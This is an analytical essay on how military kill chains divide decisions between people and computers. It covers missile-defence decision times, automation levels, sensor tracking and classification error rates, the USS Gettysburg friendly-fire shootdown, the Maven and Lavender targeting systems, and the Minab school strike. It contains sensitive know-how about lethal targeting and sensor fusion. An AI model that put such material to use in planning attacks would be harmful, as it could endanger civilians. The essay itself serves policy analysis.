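People have only part of that time to decide. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, its interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the computers and launcher need 15 seconds to form a firm track and fire. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly 5 kilometres, and the slower missile covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. The ship must therefore launch before the missile comes within 6.5 kilometres, about 70 seconds after it crosses the horizon. Subtracting the 15 seconds leaves people 55 seconds to decide. With the faster missile, they have 7 seconds.

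| First detection | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Left for people | Time to impact at 850 m/s | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar, 28 km | 92 s | 55 s | 32 s | 7 s |
| Aircraft's radar, missile 120 km from the ship | 400 s | 6 min | 141 s | 2 min |
| Aircraft's radar at its horizon, 378 km | 21 min | 20 min | 7 min | 7 min |

The last row assumes an aircraft at 8,000 metres, directly above the ship, with a radar that can detect a small missile at the horizon. The middle row, which uses the detection distance from the earlier example, is a more cautious estimate.

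A captain who wants time for a second shot has to decide sooner. If it takes 5 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, the 55 seconds for deciding shrink to about 42. A second shot at the faster missile is impossible, because the ship would have to fire its first interceptor about 3 seconds after detection, before the computers had a firm track. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, each gets about 14 of the 55 seconds.

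Networking can therefore give people more time to make decisions, as well as extend the reach of weapons. Robert Work wanted AI in general to provide that time. *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), a news report of one of his speeches, quotes his aim to "buy back the time for our humans to make decisions". The extra minutes are available only while the aircraft is on station and the link works, so a ship needs a second way of dividing control between people and computers for when it has only its own radar.

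A theatre air operations centre has far more time, since even two days of planning is about 3,000 times as long as 55 seconds. Flight times give the staff almost no reason to hand decisions to computers, but the volume of work may. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI that shortens staff decisions "from days to minutes" while people verify its recommendations. A commander can use the days saved to check the plan or to issue plans more often. An enemy who plans quickly will push the commander towards more frequent plans, but the commander still has a choice that the crew of a ship with 7 seconds does not.

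### What an error costs and what a person can add

One test for whether a computer may take a decision is whether a mistake could be undone. A computer that points a radar the wrong way can correct itself a second later. A wasted interceptor costs money and empties a launch cell, but destroying an airliner is irreversible. Holding fire can be just as final, because a missile that gets through may sink the ship. The test therefore has to compare the harm from firing by mistake with the harm from holding fire by mistake.

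Let *p* be the probability that a track is an attacking missile, *M* the loss if the ship ignores a real one, and *W* the loss if it shoots down something harmless. Firing has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than W/(W + M). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a wrong shot is nine times as bad as ignoring a real missile, the threshold is 90 per cent. A computer may estimate *p* well, but *W* and *M* express what the force values, and somebody has to set them.

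Goldfarb and Lindsay make the same separation in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, but that both may be lacking in war. A Georgia Tech article on their work lists four parts of a decision: data, prediction, judgement and action. These nearly match the four stages, except that judgement here means working out how to act in line with goals and values. A computer can select an action by itself only by applying a judgement that people made earlier.

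Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars, argues that machines may be able to replace people where the problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful. A fast, low object heading for a warship in an empty sea is a fairly well-defined problem. The same object near a busy airport is harder to interpret, and an enemy may choose to attack there for that reason. A computer may also lack useful data on missiles newer than those it was trained on.

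Lieutenant Colonel Dave Lyle of the US Air Force criticised Work's four grids because ambiguity usually grows at higher levels of command. In *Avoiding a Classic Strategy Blunder in the Third Offset*, he distinguishes framing a problem, which includes deciding what winning would mean, from carrying out a plan once someone has framed the problem. Grids help with carrying out the plan. A response that a commander delegates in advance rests on an earlier reading of the situation, and Lyle fears that it could cause unintended escalation in a fight with another nuclear power. He gives no example of this happening, but the risk bears directly on jamming and cyber operations, where an opponent may mistake an automatic act of self-protection for the start of an attack.

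The remaining test is whether a person could add anything. An officer may know that a friendly patrol is returning late, or be able to call an unidentified aircraft by radio. An officer with 55 seconds has time to make the call and perhaps get an answer, but one with 7 seconds, or with no information except the computer's own label, mainly adds delay.

When a person can add nothing to a decision, a commander still has alternatives to letting the computer decide. The commander can look for earlier warning or better information, or make the human decision beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the system may fire. If an error would be grave and the situation is too ambiguous for either a person or a computer to judge, the right choice may be to leave the weapon off and accept the risk.

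### An attempt to set the levels

Four master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School tried to do this for a whole kill chain in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020). They split air and missile defence into 17 steps and rated each from 1 to 5 both for how likely an AI error was and for how much harm it would do. They then converted the result into a level on the ten-level scale.

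Collecting data and updating tracks were rated level 10. Classifying and locating a target was rated level 7, so the computer does it and then informs the operator. Attacking the target was rated level 5. Selecting how to attack and checking the distance to friendly forces were both rated level 3, where the computer only offers options.

The students then compared the levels with the time available. In their slowest case, the defenders had 58.65 minutes to deal with a drone, and the students left every step to people. In the fastest, they had 1.51 minutes to deal with a hypersonic missile, and the students left every step to computers. The middle case, another hypersonic missile, allowed 9.72 minutes, and the levels the students had chosen for safety were too slow. The two level 3 steps alone took nearly 7 minutes, at close to the human pace of about 3.4 minutes each. The students concluded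 that a commander would probably have to accept more risk.

The exact times deserve little weight. The students estimated how fast people decide by dividing the 58.65 minutes of the slowest case equally among the 17 steps, and they recommended measuring real times in future work. They also assumed perfect detection and a single attacker, and gave classification the lowest possible likelihood of error, although air defence crews have made classification errors.

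Safety and speed do conflict, but accepting more risk isn't the only way to save time. A commander could select the attack option before the missile appears, for example by ordering two interceptors for any track that meets stated conditions. A person would still make that decision, but one of the two slow human steps would no longer take up part of the 9.72 minutes.

### Rival views of where the line belongs

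Robert Work divides decisions by whether the force is defending or attacking. In his 2017 interview with Eliason, he said the United States had to rely on machines in fast-moving, mainly defensive fields: cyber warfare, electronic warfare and "probably missile defense". For offensive lethal action, "human beings will always be making those decisions", though he added that people should revisit the question in 30 years. He did not rule out a machine that uses lethal force on a person's orders.

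His 2020 paper for CNAS is less restrictive. He expects commanders to let some machines develop, select and carry out a course of action when communications fail, and he does not limit this to defence. A force that follows both texts would need to specify whether an attack drone that loses its link may choose a new target.

*Mosaic Warfare*, a 2020 study by Clark, Patt and Schramm for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), divides the work between people and computers by type of task, an arrangement it calls "human command and machine control". The commander decides on the overall approach, enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's strength, and chooses which units within reach to make available. The software queries each unit about what it can contribute, simulates combinations of units and proposes courses of action. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks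 and runs the software again. Staff officers issue the orders at first, and the software may do so later if they come to trust it.

This keeps the goal and the choice of plan with a person, for attack as well as defence. A system that set its own tasks and approved its own plans would be outside the scheme. But the commander approves a plan rather than each shot, and the units "operate autonomously once tasked". How much control the commander keeps therefore depends on how narrowly the task describes the targets. CSBA also admits that a commander who keeps asking for new plans loses some of the speed that the software was supposed to provide. (Experiments on such software belong to the section on planning.)

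The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants human judgement to cover every use of force, though people need not approve each shot. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the people who activate an autonomous weapon must be able to judge beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They can do so only if the targets, area, duration and surroundings are tightly limited. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict. It would restrict the rest and require human supervision, which could still permit a warship's close-in gun.

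The type of target therefore matters more to the ICRC than whether the force is attacking. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. These objects stay military, while a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon finds it. It is harder still to judge whether a person may be attacked, since a soldier may surrender or be wounded moments before a strike. In August 2026 the ICRC and the United Nations jointly called the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports. *Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, stresses that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

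Others expect the need for speed to decide how much control people keep. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that any military that keeps people in or on the loop "will lose", at least in the decisive early engagements of a war. The prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 at the latest. As a sign of the trend, he cites the American strikes on Iran in 2026, in which planners using AI-enabled software carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. That rate, about 340 a day, shows how fast a force can plan with such tools, but the example includes no comparison with a force that had removed people from the loop.

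Lacey's argument is strongest where many attacks arrive at once, because better AI could coordinate them and shorten the time for each decision. It is weaker where a weapon's flight time is the limit, since a missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes 21 minutes to cover 378 kilometres even if AI made the decision to launch it instantly. INSS's *Decision advantage in cognitive warfare part 2*, from the US National Defense University, predicts that advantage will come less from faster individual decisions than from keeping computers aligned with the commander's intent as the situation changes. Both this and Lacey's argument are predictions made without evidence from a war between two highly automated forces.

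Lacey also wants officers to understand war more deeply, because their intentions would still guide the machines. His officers would make their judgements before the fighting starts, as commanders often would under the ICRC's approach. Lacey and the ICRC disagree about how much a person may leave undecided when switching the system on.

### Offence and defence in hard cases

Work's line is easy to state in an order, and it fits the close-in gun well. It depends on defence being both more urgent and safer to automate. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot system, which was defending against missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, both friendly aircraft with people aboard (CNAS, 2017).

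Having a person decide to fire does not guarantee the right decision either. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the part operators played when air defences shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Malaysian one in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020. People fired in all three cases, killing 764 passengers and crew. None of these shots would have counted as dangerous under Work's line, because they all came from defensive weapons, but they would have under the tests for ambiguity and irreversible harm.

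The ICRC's line and Work's sometimes give opposite answers.

| Case | Work's line | ICRC's line | Where the five tests point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun against missiles, in open sea | May delegate | Allows, with supervision | Delegate, because there are only seconds and little else looks like the target |
| Gun guarding a base against people | Defensive, so may delegate | Bans | Keep a person, because intent is unclear and a death is final |
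| Drone that hunts military radars | Offensive, so a person decides | Allows, within limits | Delegate only where no friendly or civilian radar could match |
| Missile battery in airspace shared with airliners | May delegate | Restricts, because civilians are present | Delegate against ballistic missiles, keep a person for anything that could be an aircraft |
| Return fire at a rocket launcher | Unclear | Allows if no civilians are near | Keep a person |

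Return fire is difficult to classify because its purpose is defensive but it attacks enemy ground. A radar can calculate where a rocket came from while the rocket is still in the air, and the launcher may drive away within minutes, so there is some pressure to hurry. But return fire cannot stop the rockets already in flight. Automatic interception is justified because there are only seconds in which to stop a rocket, and that reason does not apply to a strike on the launcher. In the few minutes before the launcher leaves, an officer with a drone overhead can check whether its crew has parked beside a house.

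## Detecting, tracking and identifying: the sensor grid

An officer who uses a drone to check whether a rocket launcher has parked beside a house already believes that the object on the screen is a rocket launcher. That belief comes from several earlier steps, most of which computers carried out alone. The last step, identification, belongs to the command grid under the three-grid scheme, but this section covers it with the others because it depends so heavily on sensor data.

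### From an echo to a track

A radar receives echoes from waves, rain and birds as well as aircraft. Its computer reports only echoes above a threshold strength, so lowering the threshold picks up fainter objects but also produces more false detections. Image software works similarly, drawing a box around any patch of an image that scores above a threshold. Engineers or operators choose the thresholds, and nobody confirms individual radar detections.

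People usually check what software detects in video. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in imagery, began in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it, according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Maven's models now put a yellow box around each potential target in live video, and a person checks the label.

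A track requires more than one detection. *Plots, Tracks and Labels* explains that in air traffic radar, a computer compares detections from successive scans and joins those that could have come from the same aircraft. Suppose it declares a firm track after three detections in four scans. A real target that the radar detects on 80 per cent of scans will pass this test 82 per cent of the time. Noise that produces a false detection in the same small area on one scan in a thousand will pass about four times in a billion. Waiting for several scans delays the track. With one scan every 2 seconds, the first and fourth scans are 6 seconds apart, and a missile flying at 850 metres a second covers about 5 kilometres in that time.

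### One object or two

When several sensors report, the computer must work out which reports describe the same object. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes systems that form a single track for each aircraft by combining data from several kinds of radar with the positions the aircraft broadcasts. Military systems do the same for targets that may not broadcast their positions.

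The basic test of whether two reports describe the same aircraft compares the distance between them with their combined expected error. If one radar's typical error is 100 metres and another's is 300, the combined error is √(100² + 300²), or about 316 metres. Two reports 500 metres apart differ by 1.6 times that amount, so a program that accepts anything up to three times the combined error will treat them as one aircraft. It will also merge two fighters flying 500 metres apart. Lowering the limit to the combined error itself would separate the fighters, but it would split a single aircraft in two about a third of the time. Programs also compare height, course and speed, but this helps less when aircraft fly in formation.

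The test also assumes that the radars are aligned to the same north. If one is misaligned by 0.3 degrees, an aircraft 300 kilometres away appears almost 1.6 kilometres to the side, and even the looser limit produces two tracks for the one aircraft. Computers do all this matching alone. Operators step in when something on the display looks odd, and some errors are easier to notice than others.

| Error | Usual cause | What the operator sees | Danger |
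|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks for one object | Misaligned radars, or a limit set too tight | Two symbols moving in parallel, perhaps with different identities | A crew fires at the "unknown" twin of a friendly aircraft |
| One track for two objects | Close formation, or a limit set too loose | One symbol, until a second appears beside it | A crew sends one missile against two attackers |
| Swapped identities | Two tracks cross or pass close together | Two normal symbols, perhaps with a sudden turn where they met | The "hostile" label follows a friendly aircraft |
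| Broken track | The object drops out of radar coverage | The symbol disappears and a new, unidentified one appears nearby | The earlier identification is lost |
| Out-of-date record | No fresh readings, or nobody has rechecked a site | A symbol gliding in a straight line, or an ordinary map marker | A crew attacks what used to be there |

Swapped identities and old map markers are the hardest to catch, because the display looks normal.

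In 2003 a US joint-service group, the SIAP System Engineering Task Force, set out eight measures of such errors in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0*. Four cover the completeness, clarity, continuity and accuracy of tracks. Three cover the completeness, correctness and clarity of identities. The last, commonality, covers whether different units hold the same picture. It is useful to measure the completeness and correctness of identities separately because a network can label every track and get many of the labels wrong.

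### What kind of object it is

Classification adds the type of object to its position and motion. For ground targets this mostly means recognising vehicles in images.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now old. In tests reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. Officials have since talked more about speed. One told The Cipher Brief, in *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, that the delay before the models return detections had improved by 80 per cent in a year. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, has also written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them Maven's, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth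 Says*. Accreditation is a good sign, but a commander needs to know the error rate in the local terrain and current weather. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the errors could be brought under control, and that this "needs to be continually tested".

Researchers outside the programme have published scores for eight families of freely available detectors. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested them on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best model scored 29.3 per cent in average precision. This measure combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all threshold settings, so it is not the percentage of correct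 answers. On a stricter version of the score, no model reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, while every unmodified model reached at least 58 per cent for people who appeared large in the frame.

These models had learned from civilian pictures, so software trained on military images should do better. Some of the low scores came from trivial disagreements, such as whether the box around a tank should include the gun barrel. But extra training on civilian drone footage raised one model's score on views from the air from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent and lowered its score on views from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent. The test counted both tanks and vans as "vehicles", so even a perfect score would have left a person to judge which were a threat.

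Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, did train a detector on military vehicles, using 360 photographs of 15 types. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Adding training pictures with AI-generated camouflage raised the second score to 69.9 at no cost to the first. The test photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was plain to see, and the difficulty lay in telling similar types apart. A drone camera looking down from a few thousand metres has a harder job. (The scores are not directly comparable with those of Liezenga and colleagues, who used a different test and a more lenient measure for their headline figure.)

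*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that developers mostly build and test camera-based drone detectors in clear air. A detector's published score may therefore be of little use to a crew working in fog.

### Why half the alerts can be wrong

Even a good classifier produces many false alerts when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 50 are military. The classifier flags 90 per cent of the military objects, which is 45, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950, which is 47 or 48. Only about 49 per cent of its alerts are correct.

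The same classifier labelled almost 95 per cent of the 1,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 95 per cent accurate too, because 950 of the objects are harmless. If only 5 of the 1,000 were military, about 8 per cent of the alerts from the same software would be right.

A second sensor with the same error rates can help a great deal, depending on how the crew combines the two sensors' reports and whether the sensors' errors are independent.

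| Rule for raising an alert | Military objects found, of 50 | Harmless objects flagged, of 950 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Either of two independent sensors | 49.5 | 92.6 | 35% |
| Both of two independent sensors | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |
| Both, but half of each sensor's false flags have a shared cause | 40.5 | 24.4 | 62% |
| Both, with identical errors | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |

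Requiring agreement raises the share of correct alerts to 94 per cent, but it nearly doubles the number of missed targets, from 5 to 9.5. This may suit an attack on parked vehicles, but it would be much less suitable for a ship under missile attack.

The last two rows are the most worrying. Two cameras looking through the same fog don't provide independent evidence, nor do two analysts who check the same database. If both analysts rely on the same old record, the second adds only false reassurance. This is especially likely with buildings, because they don't move and so nobody sees a reason to check them again. In 2026 an American missile hit a school at Minab, Iran. The school had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Any record from before the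 wall would place the school on the base.

### Friend, enemy or civilian

An object's type often does not show whose side it is on. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and a pickup truck may belong to anyone.

Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to OTA's *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress. The study covers three ways to identify aircraft: sending a coded query that friendly aircraft answer, recognising an aircraft without its cooperation, and checking with civilian air traffic control. Once computers have suggested an identity, an officer can confirm or change it and, if there is time, should do so before anyone fires.

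A valid reply to the coded query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), is a strong sign of a friend. Silence is harder to interpret, because it may come from an enemy, an airliner without military equipment, or a friend when either side's equipment has failed. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft are in the air and one missile is coming in. If the system misses one reply in a hundred, an average of 0.2 friends will be silent, so silence points fairly strongly to the missile. If it misses half the replies, an average of ten friends will be silent, so a silent contact is much more likely to be a friend than the missile.

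On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea mistook a US Navy Super Hornet returning to its carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the ships. The cruiser shot down the jet, whose crew ejected. It fired a second missile at another returning Super Hornet, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

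Almost every source that could have corrected the label was impaired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on several intermittent IFF faults, including out-of-date returns on the display and replies that did not match the tracks shared through the Cooperative Engagement Capability. Link 16 had been dropping out. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

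The operators did not know that their IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and had not been told about the fault. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew could not tell from the symbols on their screens that the replies were missing because of the cruiser's own equipment.

The Navy put more weight on human failings. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The investigators also found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available. Better training might well have prevented the shootdown, but equipment problems also contributed. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board",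 and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

### Where the sensors look next

A label also affects where the sensors point. A ship's computer automatically turns the radar towards a suspicious track. With drones, a person usually decides where to look, often in response to a software alert. Looking again is the natural way to settle a doubt, but a camera that follows one truck cannot watch the others, and an analyst told that the truck is suspicious may see its cargo as suspicious too.

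During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most of the surveillance was pointed at his compound. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

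The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the survivor's account is accurate, the mistake was treating it as a threat. Shabibi does not establish what else the commander knew, so it is hard to say how much the detection contributed, but without it the commander would not have had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat.

### How a label limits later choices

The people who choose targets and weapons work from the objects that earlier steps pass to them. They can reject a false alert if they have the time and information to recognise it, but an object that the software missed or wrongly classified as civilian never reaches them. To find those errors, a force has to have people check a sample of what the software did not flag.

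Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates the first problem with a fictional case. Software gives a man a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, runs short of time and confirms the score. The story shows how someone can approve a label without having checked it, even without automation bias, though it is not evidence of how often this happens.

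To question a label, an operator needs to know three things about it.

The first is its source, which includes which sensors contributed, whether they share a database or a fault, and whether a person or a rule assigned the identity. The operator also needs to know which sensors aren't working. The second is its age, which should be given separately for position and identity, because a radar may have updated a track's position a second ago while nobody has checked its identity for an hour. The third is confidence. A label marked "80 per cent" should be right about 80 times in 100, in similar weather and with a similar mix of objects. A classifier's raw score doesn't necessarily mean this, as the survey with 5 military objects instead of 50 shows.

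On the *Gettysburg*, the symbol would have been marked "unknown: no IFF reply, own IFF faulty" instead of just "unknown". Nobody can read that much detail for hundreds of tracks, so the display should show it automatically when a crew is about to treat a track as hostile.

The detail can also be lost when a track is sent to other units. Link 16 has a separate category for "suspect" tracks that the older Link 11 lacks, so a track that one ship labels suspect can appear as hostile on another ship's screen.

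## Choosing and approving targets at the operational level

At the operational level, analysts put many sites on their target lists long before a war, so the record on which a site's label is based may be years old. There is plenty of time to check the record, but civilians are protected only if somebody uses that time to make sure it is still true.

### The targeting cycle

Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*, the public American manual on the subject, describes a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the attack, and then starts again. The table divides the work by the question someone must answer rather than by phase.

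| Step | Question | Who usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What should the attacks achieve? | The theatre commander, under political direction |
| Nomination | Which sites or forces matter to that objective? | Intelligence analysts and the staffs of the air, land and naval forces |
| Vetting | Is the intelligence about the site correct and current? | Analysts, some of them from outside the command |
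| Legal and civilian-harm review | Is an attack lawful, and how many civilians might it harm? | Military lawyers, targeting staff and civilian-harm specialists |
| Approval | Should the force attack, and how soon? | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority |
| Execution | Has anything changed since the approval? | The operations centre and the crew |
| Assessment | What did the weapon hit, and did that help? | Intelligence analysts |

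A commander's objective might be to keep enemy missile boats out of a strait. Analysts study where the boats get fuel, crews and orders, and they nominate a naval base as a target. Other analysts vet the nomination by checking whether the evidence shows that the site is a naval base and that the enemy still uses it. Lawyers and targeting staff then ask whether the law of war and the commander's rules permit an attack. They check the site against a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, and estimate how many civilians the blast might kill. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision. Finally, a board ranks the remaining targets, and the commander approves the list.

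The later checks depend on the vetting. If a school is wrongly recorded as a naval barracks, a lawyer may give an opinion that would be correct for a barracks but doesn't apply to the school. Staff also base their estimate of civilian deaths on the building's recorded use, so that estimate will be wrong too. Yet vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

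Assessment has three stages. In the first two, analysts establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). At this stage, a staff can learn that its records were wrong.

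A target is "deliberate", or planned, if the staff select it early enough to put it in the daily order to the squadrons. The commander or a deputy approves planned targets as a list, and a few sensitive ones go to the defense secretary or the president. A "dynamic" target, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel, turns up too late for the daily order. The commander delegates authority to approve dynamic targets beforehand, often to a senior officer on duty in the operations centre or to the commander of the troops involved. During the al-Baghdadi raid, for example, the ground commander called in the attack on the vehicle that Maven had detected. A dynamic target needs the same identification, legal basis and estimate of civilian harm as a planned one, but the staff may have only minutes to produce them.

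### What Maven does in the cycle

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions but does not itself carry out an attack. Project Maven's image-recognition models supply part of its data.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven is used, drawing on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data in one picture. When a user picks a target, the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack it and proposes a course of action, including a direction of approach and a choice of munitions. Stanley said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti,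 2026), a Semafor report, says that Maven can also suggest targets, which gives it a part in nominating them as well as in planning attacks.

According to Albergotti, military AI has so far been most useful for finding unknown or moving targets. It is less useful for fixed sites that analysts identified long ago, where Maven depends on what the target database already contains.

Use of Maven has spread quickly. DefenseScoop reported in May 2025 that the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion, and that more than 20,000 people across the US forces were using the system. NATO bought a version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. NATO members still apply their own legal rules, so one country's officers may approve a target on the shared display that another country's pilots must refuse to strike.

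The role of language models inside Maven is less clear. Klare reports that the Pentagon combined Maven with Anthropic's language model, Claude, in late 2024. In his account, commanders can ask for lists of a given type of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, and have the software rank them by importance. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Albergotti describes a more modest role for the model, scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

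These reporters may be describing the same function. If an officer asks for every radar station in a province and the model returns a list from the database, one reporter could call that summarising and another could call it suggesting targets. A commander has more need to know whether the model can add a site that no analyst has nominated, which none of these accounts makes clear. The model may also change while the procedure stays the same. Klare writes that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from serving the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon has turned to OpenAI and others. A commander can't assume that the new model makes the same mistakes as the old one.

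### How long a person has for each target

Suppose a staff receives 1,000 nominations a day and has ten reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift without a break. Together they have 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes for each nomination. If 100 difficult nominations take an hour each, 1,200 minutes remain for the other 900, or 80 seconds each.

| Nominations a day | Time for each, with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed to give each an hour |
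|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 9 |
| 340 | 21 minutes | 29 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 84 |

The ten reviewers are an assumption, since the size of the real staff is not public. The middle row is roughly the number of targets American forces attacked each day in Iran. Many of those targets came from lists that analysts had built over years, so much of the checking should have been done before the war. The calculation applies best to checks that cannot be done in advance, such as looking at a recent photograph.

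A staff short of time could sensibly sort the targets by risk, giving two minutes to a launcher in open desert and an hour to a building in a town. But the sorting relies on the same records, so a school that the database lists as a barracks inside a naval base will look like an easy case.

Small error rates also add up. If one record in 200 is wrong and the reviewers catch four errors out of five, a list of 1,000 targets still contains one wrong site.

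### Israel's target-generating systems

Some of the most detailed claims about hurried reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described the Gospel, software that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, had already told an Israeli newspaper that a machine produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

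In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, writing for the same two outlets, described a second system, Lavender, which rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Abraham's main sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. They also said that early in the war an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. If the 90 per cent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 1,000 names in less than six hours.

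The Israeli military rejected this. In a statement that The Guardian published, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

The two sides disagree less about the software than they appear to, because a database that combines several kinds of intelligence into a score could fit either description. They mainly disagree about whether officers carried out the independent examination. The military has stated what its rules require, whereas Abraham's sources describe what they say happened in their units. Records of how long reviews took and how many names reviewers rejected could settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

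Ratings of people are also harder to check than lists of buildings. Whether someone is a militant has to be inferred from their behaviour and contacts, and a photograph rarely confirms it. A building's use is often visible from above or can be found in a web search, which makes the best-documented failure of 2026 more striking.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had struck the school with two cruise missiles. According to news reports, the Pentagon's preliminary findings also pointed to American forces. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central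 Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The intended target was the naval base next to the school, which belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once included the school building. By 2016 a barrier separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to CNN findings summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Air Force Times notes that by 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. American target records still listed the building as a Guard facility.

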